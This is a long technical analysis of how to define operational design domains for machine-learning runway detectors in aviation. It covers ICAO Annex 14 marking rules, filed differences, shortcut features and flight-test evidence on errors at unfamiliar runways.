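Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that aviation needs its own way of building an ODD. They wrote the paper as part of the work on the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard for machine learning in aircraft. They describe driving ODDs as scenario-based and their own as data-centric.

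In the scenario approach that ISO describes, a developer takes part of the ODD, such as a wet motorway with two lanes, and adds the behavior of other road users, such as a van cutting in. The developer then specifies the desired response and fills in speeds and distances until the scenario can be run as a test. Some tests should lie outside the ODD, to check that the system deactivates when it should.

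Kaakai and colleagues instead classify each data point the model may receive by its position relative to the parameter ranges and by whether the model learned from it. Nominal data lie inside the ranges, an edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, and an outlier lies outside the ranges. A novelty, the category that also appears in EASA's guidance, lies inside the ranges only because the developer left out a parameter.

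Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a takeoff model whose ODD consists of altitude and Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. If temperature is not a parameter, the model receives an ordinary-looking input and responds as if conditions were different. Both altitude and Mach number are in range, so a monitor that checks only those would not flag the input. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may be unable to detect novelties at all, because developers who knew which feature to look for would already have made it a parameter.

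For runway detection, the data approach fits better. Few other actors affect a landing, and "a 3° approach to an asphalt runway with threshold stripes in clear daylight" is a complete scenario but leaves most of the image undetermined. A system's success in that scenario at one airport therefore gives limited information about how it will perform at the next. However, the contrast with driving is less sharp than the paper's wording suggests, because ISO's scheme also includes perception scenarios and a carmaker's vision networks depend on training data as Daedalean's do.

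The paper also does not show that attributes work for roads and fail for runways. Kaakai and colleagues do not apply automotive guidance directly because aviation has a different regulatory approach, stricter assurance requirements and established engineering standards that any new standard must be compatible with. They leave a full comparison of the two industries' ODDs to future work. They sort parameters into environmental conditions, the aircraft's operation and the health of its systems, with no separate group for scenery. They mention airports only when describing the wider system's domain, alongside city pairs and routes, which is closer to an airport list than to a set of airport parameters.

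### How far airports resemble roads

The United States has about 5,000 public-use airports, few enough that a company could in principle maintain a list of them all. Roads have no natural unit to count. A car on a motorway passes 100 km of varied scenery in an hour, whereas each landing test adds at most one new runway end. Adjacent kilometers of motorway look alike, so the car's advantage is smaller than the distance suggests, but it is still large. A carmaker can therefore test an attribute such as "separated opposing traffic" at far more distinct places than the developer of a runway perception system can test "threshold stripes".

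Automated cars also revisit places much more often than aircraft do. China and the United States together had 8,000 robotaxis in more than two dozen cities in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News, or roughly 300 per city. If 300 cars each drive 200 km a day in an area with 2,000 km of streets, they pass along the average street 30 times a day, so the company soon learns of a new lane marking or a closed junction. Large airports are busy too, but a private pilot diverted to a small field may be the first to use the system there in months. Parameters are most useful at such fields, where nobody has recently checked that the parameter values are still correct.

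A car can usually stop. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s², it comes to rest from 60 km/h in 35 m and from 130 km/h in about 160 m. Stopping can cause problems, as it did in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals and Waymo cars stood still at junctions, but a stationary car gives someone time to deal with the situation. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback is a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the approach and climbs away. Go-arounds are routine in good weather, and Daedalean's system supports them by ending its guidance 0.3 nautical miles out, when an aircraft on a typical 3° path is still tens of meters above the runway.

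Both fallbacks need something to trigger them. If the detector finds no runway at an unfamiliar airport, the pilot can see that the guidance is gone. If it misplaces the runway corners, the display still shows a plausible position, and the pilot has to notice the error by looking outside, which is possible in the daytime visual conditions of EASA's example. The argument would be much weaker for a system that lands by itself or in low cloud, because no one would be comparing the display with the view outside.

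Airports compare best with roads on maintenance. Highway authorities build and repair motorways to national design standards, so the word "motorway" can stand for many properties. Many airports operate under rules derived from Annex 14, the international standard for aerodromes, and runway markings are probably more uniform across the world than road markings. City streets vary more than motorways or airports. But authorities set these standards for drivers, pilots and the wheels of vehicles and aircraft, so a runway can pass inspection and still look unlike anything in a network's training data.

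### Whether the road precedent carries over

Put as an inference, the precedent runs: regulators approved attribute-based ODDs for roads, so they can approve them for airports. It needs four premises.

1. **Regulators have approved driving systems for roads they did not name.** This holds. Regulation 157 defines its roads by their properties, and Germany approved Drive Pilot under it.
2. **The attributes did the main work of keeping those systems safe on new roads.** This holds only in part. Barriers and bans on pedestrians removed serious hazards, but Drive Pilot also relied on a map, several kinds of sensor and a driver who could take over.
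3. **Airports are like roads in the respects that mattered.** Airports match or exceed roads in maintenance. They offer fewer distinct places for testing and, away from the busy airports, fewer visits, and an aircraft can't stop.
4. **A list of airport parameters predicts a camera-based detector's errors.** The road approvals provide no evidence for this, since no one made them by measuring how a runway detector performs.

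The precedent shows that regulators can approve a system for places they haven't named. It doesn't show which airport parameters an applicant should choose or whether any choice is sufficient. Drive Pilot and Waymo are better precedents for a cautious arrangement in which airports qualify by their parameters and someone surveys each one before the system is used there. For a runway, the survey could be a few recorded approaches, but someone would have to fly them before a diverted pilot could use the system there.

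## Conformity to international airport standards as a boundary

An applicant might not need to write its own list of airport parameters, because there is already an international description of what a runway should look like. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes it as Annex 14 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The proposal is to define the ODD as "runways that conform to Annex 14, subject to filed differences". A filed difference is a state's notice to ICAO that its rules or practice depart from an international standard. This would be a parameterized ODD in one line, with ICAO supplying the parameters and their permitted values.

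The current text is the ninth edition of ICAO's *Annex 14 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), as changed by Amendment 18, whose marking rules have applied since 27 November 2025. ICAO issued a third corrigendum to that edition, *Annex 14* (2026), in June 2026.

### Standards, recommended practices and the reference code

States undertake to conform to a Standard, which uses the word "shall", and must notify ICAO if they can't. They only undertake to try to conform to a Recommended Practice, which uses "should". The runway marking rules include both. For example, a paved runway must have side stripes if its edges don't contrast with the ground beside them. On a precision approach runway, which has instrument guidance for landing in poor visibility, ICAO also recommends side stripes where the contrast is good. Two precision approach runways that contrast well with the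 surrounding grass can therefore both meet every Standard even if only one has side stripes. An applicant who writes "conforms to Annex 14" has to specify whether that includes the Recommended Practices.

Many of the rules depend on the aerodrome reference code, a number and a letter that describe the most demanding aircraft the airport is meant to serve. The number comes from the aircraft's reference field length, roughly the length of runway it needs to take off fully loaded at sea level in standard conditions. The number is 1 for lengths below 800 m, 2 from 800 m, 3 from 1,200 m and 4 from 1,800 m. The letter comes from wingspan and runs from A (under 15 m) to F (65 m to just under 80 m).

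ICAO warns against using the code number to determine runway length. Aircraft need more runway in thin air, so a high-altitude airport with code number 3 might have a runway 2,500 m long. The code number affects whether a runway must have certain markings, but the number can't be determined from a camera image or a satellite photograph.

### What the annex fixes about appearance

Runway markings must be white. Every paved runway needs its number, a dashed centerline and threshold stripes. The threshold stripes start 6 m from the threshold and are at least 30 m long and about 1.8 m wide. The number of stripes depends on the width of the runway.

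| Runway width | 18 m | 23 m | 30 m | 45 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stripes | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The copy of the annex on the Swiss civil aviation office's website gives 14, 16 and 18 stripes for the three narrowest runway widths. These are evidently misprints for 4, 6 and 8, since 14 stripes would have a combined width of 25 m and the runway is only 18 m wide.

The rule has an exception for runways at least 45 m wide that are not precision approach runways. On these, the airport may paint the runway number between the stripes instead of above them. This requires a gap of 22.5 m in the middle, which leaves room for only three stripes on each side of a 45 m runway. A runway with six stripes can therefore be either 23 m or 45 m wide. For much of the approach, a detector also can't make out individual stripes to count.

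Aiming-point markings are two broad white stripes. ICAO requires them on paved instrument runways with code numbers 2 to 4. On other paved runways, it at most recommends them where the aiming point needs to be easier to see. Their position and size depend on the landing distance available, which is the length of runway declared usable for landing.

| Landing distance available | Minimum distance from threshold | Stripe length | Stripe width | Space between stripes |
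|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 800 m | 150 m | 30–45 m | 4 m | 6 m |
| 800 m to under 1,200 m | 250 m | 30–45 m | 6 m | 9 m |
| 1,200 m to under 2,400 m | 300 m | 45–60 m | 6–10 m | 18–22.5 m |
| 2,400 m and over | 400 m | 45–60 m | 6–10 m | 18–22.5 m |

If the runway has lights that show pilots the correct approach slope, the markings must instead start where that slope begins. Their position also affects the flight path. On a 3° approach, moving the touchdown point from 305 m to 400 m raises the effective angle, which Balduzzi and colleagues limit, from 4.3° to 4.8° at the point where their system's guidance ends.

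Precision runways with code numbers 2 to 4 also need touchdown zone markings, which consist of one to six pairs of bars, depending on the runway's length. The airport can choose between two patterns.

Lighting depends mainly on how pilots approach the runway and whether they use it at night.

| Type of runway | Edge lights | Approach lights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-instrument (visual approaches) | Required for night use | Recommended for night use with code number 3 or 4 |
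| Non-precision (limited instrument guidance) | Required for night use | Simple system required |
| Precision, category I | Required by day and night | 900 m system required |
| Precision, categories II and III (lowest visibility) | Required by day and night | 900 m system with extra rows near the threshold required |

The approach-light rules for the first three types apply only "where physically practicable", and the rules for the first two have further exceptions for runways used only in good visibility. A non-precision runway used only by day in good weather can therefore have no lights and still conform.

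### What the annex leaves open

The marking rules apply to runways of any color. ICAO observes in a note that black outlines make white markings easier to see on light surfaces, but the note is not part of the Standard, so a concrete runway conforms whether its white markings are outlined or plain. Airports must report the surface type, which would help someone looking up a runway's parameters but does not limit those parameters.

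The annex restricts how high objects may stand near a runway, but the surrounding land can be desert, forest or suburb. ICAO requires airports to install approach slope lights where an approach over water or featureless terrain gives pilots too little visual guidance, or where the terrain misleads them. These lights help the pilot judge the descent, but the difficult terrain is still in the image, and the lights don't make the runway's corners easier for a network to find.

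ICAO sets no range for the approach slope either. The slope must be "appropriate for use by the aeroplanes using the approach". ICAO clearly allows slopes above 3.5°, since it recommends additional touchdown lights for them.

ICAO recommends but does not require numbers and threshold stripes on unpaved runways, so a grass strip without them can meet the Standards. Even on paved runways, traffic can obscure the markings, and ICAO allows airports to vary the spacing of the aiming-point stripes to keep tire rubber off them.

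Requiring conformity does little to narrow the example domain. For paved runways, it now excludes two of the four marking schemes, "centerline and number only" and, on a strict reading, the national variant. All values of the other four parameters remain possible, so 432 of the 864 cells are left. Before Amendment 18, a runway with only a centerline and number could also conform if it was a visual runway without international airline traffic, so 648 cells conformed. The amendment removed 216 cells from the conforming domain, although no runway or detector had changed.

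An ODD that refers to Annex 14 has to name the amendment. If it refers to the current version instead, ICAO can change the domain after the regulator has approved it. Naming the amendment prevents this, but airports will still paint runways to later amendments.

### How states notify differences

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention obliges a state to notify ICAO when it does not comply with a Standard in all respects. A state doesn't have to notify differences from Recommended Practices, though ICAO's Assembly urges states to do so. In its letter to states about the latest changes, ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 18 to Annex 14, Volume I* (2025), ICAO sorts differences into three categories:

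- Category A: the state's requirement is stricter than ICAO's.
- Category B: the state's requirement is different in character, or achieves the same aim by other means.
- Category C: the state's requirement is less protective, or the state has not fully implemented ICAO's.

States can file differences on a form or through a restricted ICAO website open to member states. A manufacturer or pilot would normally look in the state's Aeronautical Information Publication (AIP), the official reference for flying there, which lists differences in section GEN 1.7. ICAO tells states to publish "significant differences" there, so the public list may be shorter than the one filed with ICAO.

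In a filing, a country identifies a paragraph of the annex, describes the difference, gives the reason and states when it expects to comply. The form has no column for naming airports, so someone who reads that a country departs from the threshold-marking rule still doesn't know which of its runways lack stripes.

"Subject to filed differences" can also mean two opposite things. If it means "except where the state has notified otherwise", a state can bring runways without stripes into the detector's ODD by filing a difference with ICAO, without changing the runways. If it means "excluding anything affected by a filed difference", a single filing can remove many runways with ordinary markings from the ODD. A Category A difference would even exclude runways for having more markings than ICAO requires.

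### Two American marking rules

The FAA sets its marking rules in Advisory Circular 150/5340-1M, *Standards for Airport Markings*. It treats the circular as binding at airports certificated for airline service and on projects funded by federal grants, but only as advice at many small airfields. The FAA also summarizes these rules for pilots in the Aeronautical Information Manual (AIM). AIM's *Runway Markings* (2017) predates the circular's current edition but shows how national and international rules can diverge.

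Under the FAA's 2017 rules, a visual runway needed threshold stripes only if international commercial flights used it or were intended to. ICAO's Standard at the time was similar, requiring stripes on visual runways only if they had code number 3 or 4 and were intended for international commercial air transport. Amendment 18 extended the requirement to every paved runway. If the FAA's rule is unchanged, an American runway without stripes that conformed to the ICAO Standard in October 2025 no longer conformed in December. This would be a Category C difference, and ICAO asked states to notify such differences by 27 October 2025.

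The runway was never covered by a detector whose domain requires stripes, as both versions of LARD do, but was always covered by one designed to work without them, like Daedalean's. The amendment changed whether the runway conformed to Annex 14 without changing whether either kind of detector covered it, so conformity cannot correctly determine coverage both before and after the amendment.

The 2017 rule on aiming points is different because it departs from a recommendation. On visual runways, the FAA required these markings only if the runway was at least 4,000 feet (1,200 m) long and used by jets. ICAO recommends them on visual runways with code number 3 or 4 where the aiming point needs to be easier to see, whatever aircraft use the runway. An American runway used only by propeller aircraft could therefore lack markings that ICAO recommends. The United States would not have to notify anyone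 of the difference, and GEN 1.7 would have no entry to explain it.

Runways outside the annex's scope can also look the same as those within it. The annex applies to airports open to public use, but *Regulatory Article 3514*, a British rule for military airfields, describes threshold stripes that start 6 m from the threshold and extend to within 3 m of the runway edge, as ICAO does. There is no reason to expect a detector to do worse on such a runway, but a strict conformity test might exclude it.

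### European specifications and accepted deviations

In the European Union, most airports with airline traffic hold certificates based on EASA's design specifications, CS-ADR-DSN. These draw heavily on Annex 14, but EASA maintains them separately, so the two can change at different times. An applicant who wants to use European certificates as evidence of conformity to Annex 14 has to compare the two texts provision by provision.

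The specifications also don't apply uniformly to every certified airport. The national authority agrees a certification basis with each one. This can include a different solution with an equivalent level of safety, or special conditions where a specification doesn't suit the site. EU rules let authorities accept deviations that existed before the rules took effect, if a safety assessment supported them. The authority records these in a Deviation Acceptance and Action Document for that airport.

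Most such deviations probably concern distances and slopes on the ground, which hardly affect a camera. But a certificate alone doesn't show whether an airport's deviations involve markings or lights. To find out, the applicant would have to read each airport's documents, which means reviewing airports one at a time, much as it would for an airport list.

### The argument from conformity

An applicant who relies on Annex 14 needs four premises:

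1. The annex fixes the features that affect the detector's errors.
2. States report where their rules or practices depart from it.
3. Individual runways comply with the rules that apply to them.
4. The published records are current.

The annex specifies markings in detail but does not fix pavement color, surroundings or approach slope, and no airport standard covers some things that change an image, such as shadows. The applicant can argue that the detector relies only on markings and the runway's shape, but would have to show this by testing. It is safer to make surface, surroundings and slope separate parameters, though the applicant would then be conceding that conformity is not enough.

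ICAO concedes that the timeliness and currency of notifications "is not entirely satisfactory", a point its Assembly and Council have noted repeatedly. A state that has reported no difference from the threshold-marking rule may comply fully or may simply not have replied. The applicant could instead read each state's marking rules directly, which is manageable for a company that sells in five countries but much harder for one that wants worldwide coverage.

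Some runways may not meet ICAO standards even in a state whose rules fully match them. ICAO requires states to certify airports used for international operations but only recommends certification for others open to the public, which include many of the small fields that private pilots use. A certificate shows that the airport met the specifications when the certificate was issued and that the authority judged it able to keep meeting them. In its assessment of Amendment 18, ICAO expected that airports without the newly required threshold markings might need one to two years to add them. Some paved runways could therefore still lack these markings in late 2027.

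ICAO's audit program assesses how well states implement and oversee the standards, so a good result for a state would not show what share of its runways have the right paint. ICAO also planned to wait until the next revision of its audit questions to consider whether the changes to visual aids required new questions. Daily inspections are better evidence. Airports must inspect the runways, taxiways and aprons at least once a day if the code number is 1 or 2, and at least twice if it is 3 or 4. However, inspectors look for hazards to aircraft and may accept stripes that are too faded for a network to detect.

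Records can be out of date even when the runway complies. ICAO requires airports to report changes in conditions without delay, including construction work, snow and failed lights. Lists of differences vary more in how current they are. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) is a good model because it gives its effective date, 14 May 2026, and the edition and amendment of each annex it covers, so readers can tell whether it takes account of a recent change. They have no such assurance with unofficial databases, such as the one that Bougacha and colleagues had to correct.

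Small failure rates add up across these steps. If states' reports, runways' compliance and published records were each right for 95% of runways, with independent errors, all three would be right for only about 86%. Roughly one runway in seven would then differ from its description in some way. Many of those differences would be harmless to the detector, but it would be impossible to tell which from the paperwork.

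### Using individual provisions as parameters

The annex is more useful as a source of parameter values than as a pass mark. Instead of requiring conformity, the applicant can copy the provisions that describe visible features into the ODD, for example:

- a paved runway 23 to 60 m wide, with white markings
- the number of threshold stripes that Amendment 18 gives for that width, with the runway number above them
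- aiming-point markings that start 300 to 400 m from the threshold.

Anyone with a recent aerial photograph can check these conditions without knowing the reference code or what the state has filed. An American visual runway with the right stripes is inside the boundary even if no American rule requires them, and so is a British military runway. A certified European runway with an accepted deviation in its markings is outside it if the deviation is visible in the photograph.

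Exact dimensions also let a developer count how many images in the dataset show each number of stripes, and see where ICAO allows a choice, such as side stripes or the two touchdown zone patterns. If every training runway has side stripes but the ODD doesn't require them, the dataset has a gap that would have gone unnoticed if the ODD had said only "conforms to Annex 14".

The applicant still has to set permitted values for surface, surroundings and approach slope, and the annex gives little guidance on choosing them. They also have to limit how worn the markings can be. That limit would have to come from tests of how faded the paint can get before the detector starts to misplace the corners. Because paint fades between one photograph and the next, someone at the airport would have to check the markings against the limit.

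## Appearance factors missing from the parameters, and shortcut features

Engineers know that paint fades, so they can add its condition to the ODD and set a limit on it. A trained detector may also depend on airport features that nobody thought to list. If such a feature differs at an unseen airport, images from that airport can be novelties in EASA's sense.

### The sufficiency condition

A parameter list is sufficient if, for someone who already knows its values, knowing which airport it is tells nothing more about the detector's error:

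P(error | parameters, airport) = P(error | parameters)

The left side is the probability of an error given the parameter values and the airport, and the right side is the probability given the parameter values alone. An error could be a runway corner more than five pixels out of place. The parameters have to include pose and weather, because otherwise an airport where it often rains would look like an exception.

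Suppose two runway ends in the example domain are in the same cell. With matching poses and weather, the detector makes errors in 1% of images at one and 6% at the other. If each has the same number of images, a prediction based on the parameters alone would be 3.5% for both, which is wrong for both. If the difference is too large to be chance, it has a cause that is missing from the parameter list.

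An airport list meets the condition automatically, because the airport is itself the parameter. Whether a parameterized ODD meets it depends on the detector as well as the chosen parameters. Retraining the network on different images may make it depend on different features, so parameters that were sufficient for the old version may not be sufficient for the new one.

The condition does not limit how large the errors are. A detector that failed equally often at every airport would satisfy it. It is also stricter than safety requires, since nobody would mind if the error rate varied between 1 and 2 in 100,000 among airports with the same parameter values. An applicant could aim for a weaker condition, in which the error rate stays below a limit p_max at every airport in the ODD:

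P(error | parameters, airport) ≤ p_max

This allows harmless differences between airports, but an unlisted factor that causes many errors at one airport would still break it.

Engineers tend to list factors that matter to people. Balduzzi and colleagues derived their parameters from the planned operation. Their airport parameters were the surrounding terrain, the runway's length, width and type, whether its lights are on, and whether parallel runways are in view. A pilot would recognize that all of these can make an approach easier or harder, but training does not restrict a network to features that a pilot would notice.

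### Shortcut features

The usual account of this problem is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) restates its definition as reliance on superficial cues that predict well in the training data but fail when the data change. A standard example is a network that learns to recognize cows from pasture photographs and then fails on cows on a beach because it partly learned to recognize grass.

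For a runway detector, a shortcut feature is one that predicts the right answer in the data but is not part of what defines a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues name three things beside or beyond the runway that could help their network: approach slope lights, other lines parallel to the runway, and the horizon. Approach slope lights stand beside the runway at a fairly predictable distance from the threshold, so a network could use them to locate the threshold. However, the planned operation assumes no such lights, so a network that depended on them would do worse at the small airfields the system is for.

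The other two are harder to call mistakes. In a photograph, the sides of a runway and the edges of a parallel taxiway converge toward the same vanishing point, and on level ground the horizon passes through it. A network that uses these lines is using correct geometry. It goes wrong only where the geometry differs, for example in a valley, where the visible skyline is higher than the true horizon.

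A shortcut makes a parameter list insufficient when the feature the detector relies on varies among airports that share all their parameter values. For example, two runways with the same parameter values may differ in whether they have approach slope lights. If the detector relies on threshold stripes and the ODD requires them, every permitted airport has the feature, so this shortcut doesn't make the list insufficient.

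Collecting more images does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) warns that it persists when the collected data share a bias such as similar backgrounds, and more images from the same airports would have the same backgrounds. The risk may be greater for rare kinds of runway, since *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* finds that networks can depend more on shortcuts for categories with few training examples.

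Both papers study classifiers, which only label what an image shows. A runway detector must also locate the runway, so training penalizes it for marking the wrong place. This should discourage it from relying on the background alone, but the background can still help it locate the runway.

### Testing the four classes of concept

Cappi and colleagues suggest using their four classes of concept (primary, secondary, tertiary and quaternary) to check a trained model as well as to define its ODD. A developer would find out which features led to a correct detection and look up their class. If one of them was a tertiary concept, such as the color of nearby fields, the developer would treat it as a bias and remove it by changing the training data or retraining. Four features found at real airports show how well the classes work.

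**Tire marks.** Landing aircraft leave dark rubber on the runway. Cappi and colleagues class these marks as secondary. They note that people use them to spot a runway, perhaps without realizing it, but that a model must work without them because many runways have few. No published runway ODD lists them. The LARD v2 images come from busy airports, so most of the runways probably have plenty of rubber. A detector trained on these images could miss a runway at a quiet airfield, even if its markings and surface are the same. Tire marks are therefore a plausible missing parameter, and traffic volume might serve as a proxy.

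**Parallel taxiways** are also secondary concepts, because a taxiway beside a candidate makes the candidate more likely to be a runway. But a taxiway is itself a long, paved strip with clear edges, and Balduzzi and colleagues require that their system never mistake one for a runway. A taxiway can therefore help or mislead the detector, depending on whether the detector treats it as context or as a candidate. None of the classes covers a feature that can do both. Balduzzi and colleagues list parallel runways as a parameter but not parallel taxiways, which are much more common.

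**Color contrast with the surroundings.** Here the classes overlap. A clear edge between the runway and the land is a primary concept, the difference in color between them is secondary, and the color of the land is tertiary. A detector can't depend on the edge and be unaffected by the color of the land, because the land is one side of the edge. A simple measure of contrast is

C = |a − b| / (a + b)

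where a is the brightness of the runway and b that of the land. As an illustration, suppose asphalt reflects 10% of the light, concrete 35% and desert sand 40%. Asphalt in the desert then has a contrast of 0.6, and concrete in the desert less than 0.07. If surface and surroundings are both parameters, as in the example domain, the applicant can at least identify the difficult combination. But asphalt turns gray with age, so two asphalt runways in the same desert can have quite different contrasts.

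A highway has the shape and edges of a runway, and from far away the two can be hard to tell apart. Up close, the highway's different markings, cars and central divider distinguish it. A car is about as wide as a threshold stripe, so the features that identify a runway and those that rule out a highway disappear at about the same distance. Cappi and colleagues would build the list of quaternary concepts from a model's observed false detections, so highways would be added only after the model had mistaken one for a runway.

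They concede that from a few kilometers away, a detection may rely on the airport's general layout, its control tower, the runway's shape and any visible markings. From a few hundred meters, it may rely on the details of the stripes, the runway number and the markings on nearby taxiways. This complicates the classification, because the airport layout and tower are secondary concepts, which an airport may lack. A runway surrounded by grass, with no tower or taxiway, could be easy to detect at 500 m and hard at 5 km. The sufficiency condition therefore has to hold at each distance in the ODD, and testers who combine all distances into one error rate could miss a failure at long range.

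The primary class includes the stripes and aiming-point markings, and a candidate missing any primary concept is supposed not to be a runway. But Daedalean's domain includes runways that have neither. Which concepts are primary depends on the ODD, so an applicant must redefine the classes for each system.

### Errors on runways absent from training

Balduzzi and colleagues report the best direct evidence on how a runway network's errors change at unfamiliar runways. They collected more than 200,000 labeled real images at 14 airports and added 30,000 generated ones. For validation, they held back three sets of about 2,000 images each: a random selection of images, some complete approaches to runways that also appeared in training, and approaches to runways absent from training.

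They tested the second network, the runway extractor. It describes the runway in a cropped image with six numbers, including the height of the vanishing point, and gives an uncertainty for each. The table shows its errors in the vanishing point's height partway through training. If the uncertainties were accurate and the errors followed a normal distribution, about 68% of the errors would be within one predicted standard deviation.

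| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, familiar runways | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Buochs, Switzerland, new approaches | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Valkaria (X59), Florida, new approaches | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Brno, Czech Republic, new approaches | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

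A typical error on an unfamiliar runway was as large as the 95th-percentile error on familiar ones. The network was also overconfident, since fewer than a quarter of its errors fell within the range it gave. A monitor that relies on the network's own uncertainty estimates would therefore get too weak a warning when one was most needed.

These figures come from an unfinished model. But when Balduzzi and colleagues separately compared training and validation errors, they again found larger and biased errors on unfamiliar runways, and concluded that the model had memorized some aspects of its training runways. They recommend more varied runways, a simpler model or stronger augmentation (altering the training images to add variety).

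Memorization breaks the sufficiency condition even when no airport parameter is missing. If the detector does better at airports it was trained on, knowing the airport helps predict the error, even if two airports look equally easy. Adding a parameter to the ODD would not fix this. To look for missing parameters, an applicant should compare only airports that were not in the training data.

The extractor also estimates the distance from the vanishing point to the threshold. Its median error for this distance on unfamiliar runways was 17.3 pixels, almost the same as for the height, so a misplaced vanishing point could explain both errors. When Balduzzi and colleagues investigated which parts of the image the network used, they found that it was sensitive to the horizon, so the skyline could plausibly have caused these errors. They did not test this, and the unfamiliar runways may have differed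 in other ways.

To illustrate the method, they later calculated how far the network's average errors could differ on new data. They first removed one runway from the validation set because its errors were clearly biased, most likely from a lack of training data. They disclose this, and the biased runway would have distorted a later stage of the analysis. But in an application for approval, the excluded runway would be the best place to look for a missing parameter.

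### Failures in the Florida flight tests

The flight tests in March 2021 used a prototype. Its check for unusual images was switched off, and its computer was so slow that the detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds. The network had not been trained on either runway at Vero Beach, 12L or 12R. Several problems occurred during the tests, with different causes.

| Failure | Immediate cause | Evidence of a missing airport parameter? |
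|---|---|---|
| No guidance on two of four approaches to 12L | A parallel runway came into view first | No; the developers had listed multiple runways, but runway selection was unfinished |
| Brief losses of track in sharp turns | The detector ran too seldom | No |
| Distance and height slightly too low at 12R | The database had the wrong runway width | No |
| No detection on the last landing, in low light | The light was well outside the domain | No |
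| Wrong guidance on two approaches of the second flight | The system tracked something outside the runway | Possibly |
| A river with two bridges tracked between airports | It looked like a runway with two ends | Possibly |

On 12L, the system rated its estimates as very uncertain and withheld guidance, which is the safe response. A finished version would show the pilot both runways and let the pilot choose one. The prototype's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the parameters were complete. It also leaves only two successful approaches to 12L as evidence that the network could handle that runway.

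During the low-light landing, FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway when the system could not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the scene looked to the pilots. An inspector who judged from the cockpit whether the runway was "clearly visible" would have given the wrong answer for this camera.

The wrong guidance is more worrying than the missing guidance because a pilot can't tell from the display alone that the system is tracking the wrong thing. Balduzzi and colleagues report that their later check for unusual images easily catches this situation, but they do not explain why the detector chose a place outside the runway. Their appendix assigns both approaches to 12R, but according to their main account, the aircraft flew only the first three approaches of that flight to 12R and the later ones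 to a runway with a little training data. The errors may therefore not have occurred at an unseen runway, and the fading light may have caused them.

The river is the best candidate for a missing parameter. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections in the tests mostly to a lack of data and to settings that favored finding every runway over avoiding mistakes. The aircraft was cruising, so the river was outside the approach cone, and the finished system would use the aircraft's position to check whether a runway could be in view. But that check gives less protection near an airport, where a runway is in view. The developers record the surrounding terrain, but they class both open sea and a bridged river beside the threshold as water. To distinguish them, an applicant would need a parameter such as "runway-shaped objects near the approach".

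### What the saliency studies tested

Balduzzi and colleagues carried out two saliency studies on the runway extractor, using one approach each at Brno, Buochs and Valkaria.

In one test, researchers blurred a square 8 pixels wide in the 128-by-128-pixel cropped image and recorded how much the calculated position changed. They repeated this with the square in different places to map the sensitive areas. They concluded that the network was most sensitive to the runway, especially its corners and lines, and to the horizon. The Buochs maps fit this conclusion less well, because the corners mattered less and the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft came closer, particularly for the estimates of glide slope, distance and altitude.

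In the other test, they compared the errors after blurring the whole crop, only the runway, or everything except the runway. If the network uses only the runway, blurring the runway should increase the errors nearly as much as blurring everything, and blurring the background should increase them little. The errors followed this pattern for most of each approach. They marked some intervals for further examination, and at Valkaria the marked interval on the glide slope graph lasted 20 of the 58 seconds shown.

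The results give some assurance that the extractor did not rely mainly on the background at these three runways. However, all three had images in the training set, and the largest errors were on runways that had none. The developers also did not test the detector, the network that tracked the river.

Blurring could fail to reveal some of the features a network relies on. If the edges of two taxiways and the horizon all point to the same vanishing point, blurring one small square leaves most of those clues visible. Blurred grass is still green, so a network that depends on the contrast between asphalt and grass would lose little from a blurred background. Painting the background black would remove the color, but Balduzzi and colleagues avoided this because black areas make the image so unlike a normal one that this alone could cause errors. They add that such methods can provide evidence that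 a network uses the right features, but no certainty that it will generalize to new data.

### Ways to look for a missing factor

An applicant can start by comparing errors between unseen airports that share parameter values. If three runway ends in one cell have error rates of 1%, 1% and 6% under matching conditions, the applicant should investigate how the third differs. This comparison doesn't require guessing the cause beforehand. But forty runway ends spread over 864 cells will provide few pairs to compare, and estimating how much error rates really vary between airports is a separate statistical problem.

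Errors can also differ between airports for reasons unrelated to appearance. At 12R, the wrong width in the database made the distance wrong, even though the network may have read the image correctly. Balduzzi and colleagues found slightly larger systematic errors at Buochs, which they attributed to the airfield's particular approach pattern. Some of their worst apparent errors were mistakes by the human labelers. An applicant has to rule out such causes before adding a parameter.

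Editing an image tests a suspected factor more directly. A developer can remove the tire marks from a photograph, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how far the predicted corners move. If they move a lot, the detector depends on tire marks. However, a developer can only test a factor that someone already suspects. The edit can also leave traces that affect the network. Making the same change in a generated scene avoids retouching, but the developer then has to show that the scene is realistic enough.

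Attribution methods such as saliency maps can reveal a dependence that nobody suspected. But they mostly show which parts of the image the network is sensitive to, and may not show why. A bright spot on the map at the edge of the threshold could mean that the network uses the stripes, the rubber deposits or the contrast with the grass.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests an explanation-based search for shortcuts where the right answers are known. The researchers planted five misleading correlations in sets of sound recordings, and trained models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, identified the other, wind, only as "a continuous sound", and raised no false alarms on models without shortcuts. This is a good result, but the researchers knew what to check for because they had planted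 the correlations. The developer of a runway detector doesn't know how many shortcuts there are, and sound recordings are a distant comparison.

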